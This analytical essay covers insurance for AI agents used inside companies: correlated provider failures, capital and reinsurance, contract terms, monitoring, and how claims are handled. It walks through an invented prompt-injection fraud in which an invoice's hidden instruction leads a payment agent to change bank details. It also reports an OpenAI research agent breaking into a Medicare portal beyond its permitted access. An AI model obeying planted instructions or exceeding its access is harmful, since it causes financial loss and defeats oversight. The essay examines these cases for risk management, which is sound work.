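The result does not depend on the number of policies. Selling more policies makes a and b more predictable, but it does not make it easier to predict which kind of year it will be.

Suppose an event with a 2% chance of happening each year would add $500,000 to the average loss per policy, and independent losses have a standard deviation of $200,000 per policy whether or not the event happens. However many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy can't fall below $70,000, because the event alone contributes √(0.02 × 0.98) × $500,000.

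| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $212,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $72,800 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $70,030 |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $70,000 |

The first hundred policies help a great deal. After that, the carrier gains almost nothing from further growth.

A carrier can lower the floor by insuring companies that depend on different providers. If its policies were split evenly among three providers, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, the floor would fall to about $40,000. Lowering it to $10,000 would take 49 equally popular providers. Carriers can do little to spread this risk in a market where three companies have over 80% of the business.

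### The capital behind the premium

Suppose the carrier has 10,000 policies, each with an expected loss of $40,000 in an ordinary year. The shared event adds 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, to each policy's average yearly loss. This 25% increase matches the amount added for accumulation in the invented premiums for the payment agents, so the carrier collects enough to pay for the event on average.

The carrier does not collect enough premium to pay claims in a year when the event happens. Claims in that year come to $540,000 per policy, or $5.4 billion in total, and the carrier has set aside $500 million of premium for them. The other $4.9 billion has to come from capital, the money that owners put at risk, or from reinsurance.

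European rules broadly require a carrier to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. If losses were independent, about $5,200 per policy would be enough here. With the shared event, which happens once in 50 years on average, the carrier needs about $490,000 per policy. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each policy has to contribute about $39,000 a year, nearly four times the expected cost of the event. That would raise a $71,000 premium to roughly $111,000.

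Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without doing a calculation, arguing that no plausible buyer would pay a premium that covered the largest correlated loss. They also describe that loss as having no upper bound, which may be true of the damage to the economy, but a carrier's own loss is limited to the sum of its policy limits plus any legal costs it pays on top.

A once-in-200-years capital standard can also leave out such an event. If the event's yearly chance were 0.4% instead of 2%, it would fall below the standard's 0.5% threshold, and a carrier could pass the test while holding almost no capital against a $5 billion loss. Nobody has the data to tell a 0.4% chance from a 2% one, so a carrier should consider the event's cost as well as how likely it seems.

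### Which shared losses a company's controls reduce

A company can reduce what its model provider's failure costs, which is the gap between a and b in the formula, but it can't change q, the chance of that failure. If every policyholder halved the gap, the carrier's floor of $70,000 would also halve.

| Shared cause | Controls that help the payment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | Fixed model version; payment caps at the bank | The provider eventually retires the old version |
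| Provider or cloud outage | A tested backup; staff who can pay urgent invoices | The backup runs on the same cloud |
| Flaw in shared software | Narrow permissions | Only the vendor can repair the flaw |
| Common attack | Keeping the agent that reads invoices away from bank details | Attackers study the safeguards that most companies use |
| Agents reacting to one another | Limits on daily payments; a tested shutdown | The company controls only its own agent |
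| Court ruling | Records that show reasonable care | The ruling may apply however careful the company was |

Payment caps help with several of these causes, but a backup model helps mainly with outages. Software usually switches to the backup only when the main model stops responding, so it would keep using a model that misreads invoices.

An outage at one provider could also overload another if most of the first provider's customers have chosen the same backup. Trout and colleagues want common rules for rerouting requests so that demand spreads across several providers. They also suggest automatic "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents behaving abnormally, similar to how stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

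Insurers should be careful about requiring every customer to use the same safety product. For example, a rule that every AI agent must run behind one vendor's filter might reduce ordinary losses but leave the whole portfolio exposed to one bad update.

### What a reinsurer needs to know

A reinsurer that covers 10,000 AI policies with limits of $1 million has to assume that they could all lead to claims at once, unless it knows how they differ. The table traces an invented scenario in which an update to one model makes it misread the amounts on invoices.

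| What the reinsurer knows | Policies that could claim | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies and ordinary limits | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Also the provider | 4,000 | $4 billion |
| Also the model and version | 1,500 | $1.5 billion |
| Also the function: the agent pays invoices | 600 | $600 million |
| Also a $250,000 sublimit for shared model failures | 600 | $150 million |

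The reinsurer's estimate of the worst-case loss falls from $10 billion to $150 million, even though the companies and their agents haven't changed. Fallback arrangements matter in a different scenario, where the provider goes offline. If 3,000 of its 4,000 users can switch to another provider within an hour, the reinsurer can concentrate on the other 1,000.

The short record proposed earlier for the payment agent gives the reinsurer the provider and model. For this purpose it would also need the version, the fallback and any special limit. The carrier would have to update these facts during the year, since a company can change models in an afternoon. Some companies will not know which model they use, because they bought a finished agent from a vendor that doesn't disclose it.

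Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody was systematically tracking how many deployed agents depend on the same providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources. Gallagher Re warns in its report on AI liability that failures could spread across industries and countries faster than traditional catastrophes do, and that they are hard to model with existing approaches, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In September 2026, as reinsurers met in Monaco to discuss the next year's contracts, Munich Re and Swiss Re both drew attention to the risks of AI, according to Insurance Portal's *Renewals season inspires insurers to consider new opportunities*.

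The terms of those contracts would be better evidence of reinsurers' appetite than public warnings are, but reinsurers and carriers mostly negotiate them in private. Competition may lead reinsurers to accept riskier terms. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* forecasts that reinsurers will stay more disciplined about accumulation than in the last period of low prices, but describes growing pressure on them to broaden their cover. The analysis concerns natural catastrophes, but if the same pressure reaches contracts that include AI losses, reinsurers could take on the risk without measuring it.

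### Limiting the loss in the contract

A sublimit is the simplest protection. If each of the 10,000 policies pays at most $100,000 for a failure at a model provider, the event adds at most $1 billion to the carrier's claims instead of $5 billion, and the floor falls from $70,000 to $14,000. Policyholders bear the rest, but each still gets $100,000 and knows the limit in advance.

Trout and colleagues recommend a stricter approach for now: excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, such as outages, systemic defects and hallucinations. Excluding every hallucination could remove much of what an AI policy is for. If the model misreads a single invoice at one company, the carrier could argue that the loss came from the model, even though no other policyholder has a claim.

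A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same fault hits at least 100 of the carrier's policyholders. That would keep isolated mistakes covered, but a company might have to wait months to learn whether enough others had been hit. Either version requires proof after a loss that the model caused it. A sublimit seems the better compromise for most buyers.

Contracts also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay the part of the loss from any one event above $100 million, up to $500 million. A faulty model then causes 2,000 claims of $200,000 each, or $400 million in all. The reinsurer pays $300 million if the claims count as one event, but nothing if each claim counts as a separate event, because each is far below $100 million.

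Insurers use aggregation clauses to define when separate losses count as one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place. That test works badly when a model misreads invoices in 30 countries over six weeks. A better clause for AI would name the cause, for example "the same defect in the same version of a model".

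The definition of a single loss also matters within one policy. Suppose an agent sends 40 wrong payments under a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit for each loss. If each payment is $15,000, the policyholder collects $200,000 when they count as separate losses and $250,000 when they count as one. If each payment is $20,000, it collects $400,000 when they count as separate losses and $250,000 when they count as one. Neither side can know beforehand which definition will favour it, so both have a reason to agree on one before the policy begins.

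### Scenarios, pools and bonds

A catastrophe scenario describes in detail one possible disaster and what it would cost. Trout and colleagues want each AI scenario to define the event, explain how losses would spread, and estimate the largest loss to plan for, including losses expected once in 100 or once in 250 years. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done this for cyberattacks.

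Scenarios are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its probability. A carrier with good portfolio data can work out that a faulty update would cost it up to $150 million, but whether the yearly chance is 2% or 5% remains largely a matter of judgement. In the earlier example with 10,000 policies, using 5% instead of 2% would raise the event's average yearly cost from $10,000 to $25,000 per policy.

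Industry pools let insurers share losses that none could bear alone. British insurers have had one for terrorism, Pool Re, since 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA drove reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re's *Aggregate Excess of Loss Treaty Reinsurance Agreement* (2024), a draft contract, sets an annual aggregate retention, the total that the insurers it covers must bear themselves before the pool pays. A similar retention in a pool for AI losses would still give each insurer a reason to inspect its customers.

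A pool of AI insurers whose customers all depend on the same providers would have the same floor in the formula as a single insurer, despite holding more policies. The pool could save for a disaster, but at $10,000 per policy each year, it would take 50 years to collect $500,000 per policy. A global reinsurer is in a better position because it also covers earthquakes and storms, which are unrelated to AI models. This advantage is limited, because a failure that destroyed confidence in AI could also reduce the value of the shares that insurers own.

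Trout and colleagues suggest a different kind of pool, a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. US nuclear operators have one and also inspect one another's plants. The idea is attractive for shared failures because developers, unlike their customers, can prevent a bad model update.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors deposit the full sum in advance, earn a high rate of interest, and lose some or all of the deposit if a defined event happens. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and investors know far less about AI models than the developers do. A bond that pays when a named provider is offline for more than 24 hours seems feasible, since anyone can time an outage. It would be much harder to write one for a model that keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers.

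Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers. They expect simpler measures to come first, including companies spreading their work across several model providers. That costs money, so a company that does it mainly to reduce its insurer's risk will want a lower premium.

### Who pays above $50 billion

Some losses would be too large for any of these arrangements. As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues put the boundary at about $50 billion. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for disasters below that size, such as a large software outage, and virtually none for larger ones. They think governments would have to provide most of the money for those.

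The hypothetical event adds $5 billion to claims on 10,000 policies, a tenth of the $50 billion boundary for a government scheme. Payment agents and document summarisers therefore don't need one at today's scale. The total would reach the boundary if 100,000 companies each had the same loss.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, a promise that the government will pay losses above a set level. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in layers. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both layers. CSIS says Trout and colleagues suggested a $500 million first layer for AI, but they give that figure only for nuclear power.

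CSIS wants the scheme introduced in stages, because nobody can set the layers sensibly without loss data. It also wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion, and the parties settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. As CSIS acknowledges, a trigger for AI would be harder to write than one for nuclear power, because the US has about a hundred reactors in known places, while AI models run inside countless business processes.

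The main objection to a government backstop is that it weakens the incentive to take care. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that larger insurance limits create more potential for moral hazard, and that the prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect because it caps what a company can lose. A carrier that knows the government will pay above $20 billion has less reason to ask how many of its customers share a provider, even if no such loss ever happens. CSIS overlooks this effect when it says that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never pay out and "thus would cost nothing".

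Companies may expect a rescue even without a backstop, so refusing to create one would not remove this problem. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to stay out of a disaster on that scale, and that a formal scheme at least lets them charge for the protection and demand safety measures in return. They warn that the US terrorism scheme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, may have encouraged carelessness. CSIS accepts this criticism, so it puts federal money above the industry's own layers of cover.

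In the nuclear industry, the companies that run the reactors pay for the middle layer. In AI, the companies that buy insurance are mostly users of models, and a provider that releases a faulty update often owes each customer no more than a year's fees. If a levy on insurance policies funded the middle layer, careful users would pay for providers' mistakes. Charging model providers according to how many businesses depend on each model would put more of the cost on the companies that can prevent a shared failure.

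## Monitoring, policy conditions and claims after cover begins

An underwriter bases the price on the agent's model, permissions and limits at the time of the inspection, and any of these can change the following week. Trout and colleagues expect a policyholder's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal. They cite anecdotal evidence from AIUC's partners that a company's use of AI typically changes sharply when it moves from a pilot to everyday operation.

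### Three changes in one policy year

Suppose the controlled company's policy begins on January 1 at a premium of $71,000, of which $50,000 is available for claims. In April the model's provider releases a cheaper version, and the company switches to it. In July the finance director asks the bank to raise the cap from $20,000 to $60,000 per payment, because staff are tired of paying larger invoices by hand. In October the agent gets access to a second system, the supplier database, so it can correct misspelled names. This access also lets it change bank details, which it could not do before.

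The table shows how the expected loss might change. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Change | Losses a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | None | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| April to June | New model | 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| July to September | Cap raised to $60,000 | 3 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| October to December | Access to supplier database | 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

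Over the whole year, the carrier should expect claims of $105,000, about twice what it set aside. By October the right premium would be about $357,000 a year, five times what the company pays. Nobody has lied to the carrier, and each change had a sensible business reason.

### What the carrier can ask for, and what it costs the company

The simplest way for an insurer to learn about changes after cover begins is a clause that requires the company to report material ones. The UK duty of fair presentation applies before a business buys a policy, so an insurer generally has to write any later reporting duty into the contract. But "material" alone is too vague. An IT employee who gives an agent access to a database may never have heard of the policy, and probably won't know what an underwriter considers material. A better clause would list the changes that count, such as a new model, a higher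 cap or a new system that the agent can alter.

The contract could also state in advance the price of foreseeable changes. On the figures above, raising the cap to $60,000 adds about $107,000 a year to the right premium. A finance director who knew that in July would probably have kept paying the larger invoices by hand.

Repeat tests catch changes that nobody reports. Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents about once a quarter and auditing all controls once a year, with time to repair faults between two rounds of each audit. A company that doesn't make the repairs would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. But a quarterly test can miss a real decline in performance. Suppose the agent averages six mistakes in 3,000 test invoices, and the carrier treats 11 or more as a warning. If the new model doubles the error rate, the test will raise the warning only about two times in three.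 It will also raise the warning about 4% of the time when nothing has changed.

Adjusting the premium for usage would not have helped here. The company still makes 200,000 payments a year, so a charge of 36 cents per payment still comes to about $71,000.

Telemetry, the usage and safety data that a running system sends automatically, would have revealed two of the three changes. The model provider could report the new version in April and the calls to a new tool in October, but only the bank knows about the cap. Trout and colleagues list other signals, such as how often the provider blocks the company's requests, how often the company replaces its access keys, and whether the agent still stops for human approval when it should. A shift in the subjects of an agent's output could also show that its job has grown.

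Telemetry exposes more of the company's private information than other forms of monitoring. A full trace can contain supplier prices, employees' names and the amount below which nobody checks a payment. The insurer may use this data to dispute a claim, and someone suing the company may try to obtain it from the insurer. The company could instead send the insurer short notices, such as "model changed" or "new permission granted", and keep the traces itself unless it makes a claim.

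The strictest response is a policy condition, which the company must keep meeting. A carrier might require complete traces, a $20,000 cap or a current certificate. Depending on the wording, a breach can end the cover, suspend it or reduce what the carrier pays.

Certification is an awkward condition of cover because standards change. AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard every quarter, so a company that promises to stay certified is promising to meet requirements that nobody has written yet. A certificate can also lapse because the tester is too busy to retest the agent in time. If the agent misdirects a payment during a two-week gap, a strict clause could let the insurer refuse the whole claim, even if the agent passes its next test. A fairer clause would allow 30 days' grace and then raise the deductible until the company renews the certificate.

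UK law softens some of these conditions. Under the Insurance Act 2015, breaching a warranty, a strict promise in the policy, generally suspends cover only until the company fixes the breach. A carrier also can't rely on the breach of a term meant to reduce a particular risk if the company shows that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. If the company promised to keep the $20,000 cap and then raised it, the carrier could refuse a claim for a misdirected payment of $48,000, but probably not for a duplicate payment of $15,000, which the old cap would also have allowed. Businesses can agree to stricter terms if the wording is clear.

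| Response | Which changes it would catch | Cost in privacy | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | All three, if staff report them | Low | A forgotten notice can reduce a claim |
| Quarterly tests | Perhaps the new model and the database access | A tester sees real invoices | Terms may change after a bad result |
| Usage-based premium | None | Low | The final premium depends on the year's payments |
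| Telemetry | The new model and the database access | High if it includes traces | The carrier may raise the price or dispute a claim |
| Policy condition | Any change that breaches it | Low until there is a claim | High, since one breach may remove cover |

### A claim, step by step

On November 9, a fraudster sends the company an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to update a supplier's bank details. The agent changes the record and prepares two payments of $48,000 each. A reviewer compares the account on each payment with the supplier's record, sees that they match, and approves both. That evening a clerk notices the changed record, but the money has gone. The company loses $96,000 and, after a $10,000 deductible, claims $86,000.

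The company first has to contain the damage by withdrawing the agent's login, restoring the old bank details and asking the bank to recall the payments. Cyber insurers already run 24-hour hotlines that connect policyholders with lawyers and forensic firms. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to do the same, but note that few specialists yet know how to stop a misbehaving agent and return it to a safe state.

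A hasty repair can destroy evidence. Before anyone reinstalls the agent, the company should save its trace, instructions, permissions and model version, along with the original invoice, the reviewer's approvals and the bank's records. It should also save any outside content the agent read. If the hidden text had been on a web page, the fraudster could have removed it before an investigator looked.

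The claims adjuster, who investigates the loss for the carrier, then reconstructs what happened and compares it with what the company told the underwriter. In this case, the trace shows that the agent edited the supplier database, but according to the evidence file from before the policy began, the agent could not edit bank details.

Next, the adjuster has to determine whether the fault lies in the model or in how the company set it up. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same input through the model without the company's software and instructions. One run proves little, so an investigator might use a copy of the system to run the input 100 times with the company's setup and 100 times without it.

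| Version | Runs in which the agent changed the bank details |
|---|---|
| As on November 9 | 62 |
| With the old model | 57 |
| With the new model but without the company's instructions | 9 |
| Without permission to edit the database | 0 |

The April update made little difference. The model has some weakness of its own, but the company's instructions made that weakness much worse, perhaps by telling the agent to act on every supplier request. The fraud would have failed without the October permission. The reviewer was not careless, since the company had asked for a comparison with a record that the agent could now change. The investigator can't wait a year to do these reruns, because they are possible only while the provider still offers both models.

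The adjuster then applies the policy's exclusions. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the reruns give the carrier a weak case for denying the claim on that ground. Under a cyber policy, the carrier could instead argue that there was no unauthorised access, because the agent used its own valid login.

The unreported changes may matter more than any exclusion. If the policy has no notice clause, the insurer might have to pay the full $86,000. If a breach of the clause ends cover, the insurer pays nothing. If the clause reduces claims in proportion to the premium, the company gets 20%, or $17,200, because it paid a premium of $71,000 when the correct premium for the risk was $357,000.

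Finally, the carrier should use what it has learned. One claim hardly changes an estimated loss rate, and Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. They want carriers to ask for a structured report before settling any major claim. The report would cover the system, the circumstances, the agent's errors and the decisions managers made beforehand. A carrier can act on such a report long before it changes its prices. If it insures payment agents at 600 companies, it could ask all of them the same week whether their agents can edit bank details.

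### How missing logs can defeat either side

Suppose the company had kept no trace of the agent's actions during the November fraud. The bank's records would still show two payments to a new account, and the supplier database would show that somebody had changed the bank details. But if the agent shared a login with the finance team, either the agent or an employee could have made the change.

The company can't prove that the AI agent made the change, so its claim fails if the policy covers only losses caused by the agent. If the policy instead covers any misdirected payment except one caused by a failure of the underlying model, the carrier has to pay, because the company can easily prove that the payments were misdirected and the carrier can't run the tests that would show whether the exclusion applies. Trout and colleagues call such an exclusion effectively unenforceable without logs.

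A company might do better under the second kind of policy by keeping poor records, so a carrier has good reason to make complete traces a condition of cover. The condition should also state how long the company must keep them, since a company that deletes its traces after 30 days can't investigate a loss it discovers after 50 days.

### The Medicare breach and the notice clock

OpenAI took almost two months to record a break-in by one of its own agents. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance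 scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

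Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

An insurer could face the same delay. Suppose a policy requires notice within 30 days, and a company with this timeline tells its insurer on the day it tells the victim. Whether the notice is late depends on when the 30 days begin.

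| The clock starts when | Days until notice | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 83 | No |
| The security team documents the breach | At least 29 | Possibly |
| The company finishes investigating | Few or none | Yes |

The notice period should probably start when anyone in security, finance or legal first suspects a loss, and a few preliminary facts should be enough to give notice. Starting it at the break-in would punish a company for something it didn't know, while starting it when the investigation ends would let the company choose its own deadline. Because starting it at first suspicion still gives companies a reason not to look for losses, the policy should also require regular checks of the agent's traces. It should name a monitored address for notices and require that they be acknowledged.

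Delay can also leave a claim uncovered if the policy expires before the claim is made. Many liability policies are claims-made policies, which Trout explains cover only claims made during the policy period or an agreed extension. If the policy expires on August 31 and the victim complains in September, the old carrier may object that the claim came too late, and the new carrier may object that the company already knew about the breach. Policies often let a company avoid this by reporting the circumstances before the old policy ends. In many US states, a carrier can't refuse a claim for late notice unless the delay harmed the carrier, but courts tend to enforce the deadlines in claims-made policies more strictly.

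### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied old claims through the Closed Claims Project and turned the lessons into recommended practice. Doctors who adopted it received premium cuts of 15–25%. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. The project probably contributed to these improvements, but monitoring equipment also improved in those years, and there was no comparison group of doctors without the project.

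Nuclear insurers also tie premiums to plant inspections, as Trout notes. Serious incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90%, but the insurers' effect is again hard to isolate because government regulators and the operators' own inspection body were working on the same plants.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Brokers and clients resisted checks more intrusive than a questionnaire. After an attack, lawyers the insurers supplied sometimes kept findings out of the record, so the insurers didn't learn which safeguards had been in place.

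Trout (2026) replied for the same institute in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He argues that cyber insurers have begun to fix these problems by scanning customers continuously and agreeing on a few required controls. In his view, even crude prices help because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. Trout finished the underlying research before he joined AIUC. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the lawyers, and both sides want governments to require more disclosure.

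The figures cited in cyber insurers' defence are not very strong evidence. Trout and colleagues note that the best quarter of cyber insurers have loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging about 29% below the market's. But they define the best quarter by low loss ratios, so luck alone would produce a gap. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices or choosing safer customers. A German survey they cite is more relevant. Insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. However, companies that buy insurance may already have been more careful.

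The best evidence for monitoring comes from motor insurance. Trout cites a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer once monitored. That improvement separates the effect of monitoring from the tendency of safer drivers to choose it. A finance department might also reduce its model's errors if doing so lowered its premium, although it has less direct control over those errors than a driver has over speed.

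### Which of these conditions internal AI meets

Trout's December 2025 paper examines what makes insurers put effort into prevention. It is mainly about the developers of the most advanced models, but the factors it identifies also apply to companies that use AI internally.

| What encourages prevention | Does the payment agent have it? |
|---|---|
| A large policy, ideally above about $100 million | No, the company wants about $1 million |
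| A specialist insurer, or a mutual owned by its customers | Partly, since specialists exist |
| Losses that appear soon after the mistake | Mostly, because suppliers complain when they aren't paid |
| Little to gain from legal manoeuvres | Yes for lost payments, no for leaked data |
| A risk that changes slowly | Only if the company keeps the agent stable |
| No criminals who adapt | No |
| An insurer that keeps the benefit of its efforts | Weakly, since a rival can win the safer customer at renewal |

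The policy is too small to pay for monthly visits from the carrier's engineers. Of the $71,000 premium, about $21,000 is for expenses and profit, and a 15% commission would take about half of that. Insurance may also do little to make the company more careful. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, coverage seemed to make companies more careful about rare disasters, but it did little for frequent small spills and sometimes made companies less careful. Most payment errors resemble the small spills, so insurance may not do much to prevent them.

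When an internal AI agent loses a company's own money through an incorrect transfer, the company has to report the loss to claim on its insurance, and a lawyer who hides the cause doesn't bring the money back. The insurer can therefore learn from every such claim above the deductible, although Schwarcz and Wolff include incorrect transfers among the risks that insurers will struggle to observe. If the agent leaks a supplier's data instead, the company has a reason to hide the cause, as it does with the liability risks that worry Schwarcz and Wolff.

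Conditions are most likely to reduce losses from internal AI where software can easily enforce and check them. Even a carrier that can't price small differences between agents can require a payment cap at the bank and ask the bank to alert it whenever the cap changes. With such an alert, the carrier would have learned of the July increase the same day without seeing any invoices.
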